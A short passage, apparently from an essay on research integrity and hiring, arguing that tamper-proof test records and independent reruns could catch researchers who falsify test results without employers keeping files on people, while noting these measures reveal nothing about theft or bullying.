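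Developers could deal with much of the testing problem without keeping files on people. They could store complete test records where the person running the test can't delete them, and let a second team or an outside evaluator rerun a sample of the tests. They would then have a better chance of catching the researcher before he left. The stored records would also protect a researcher whose honest results annoyed her managers, because the original results would still be there. But the next employer wouldn't learn anything from these measures about theft, bullying or a hidden security breach.
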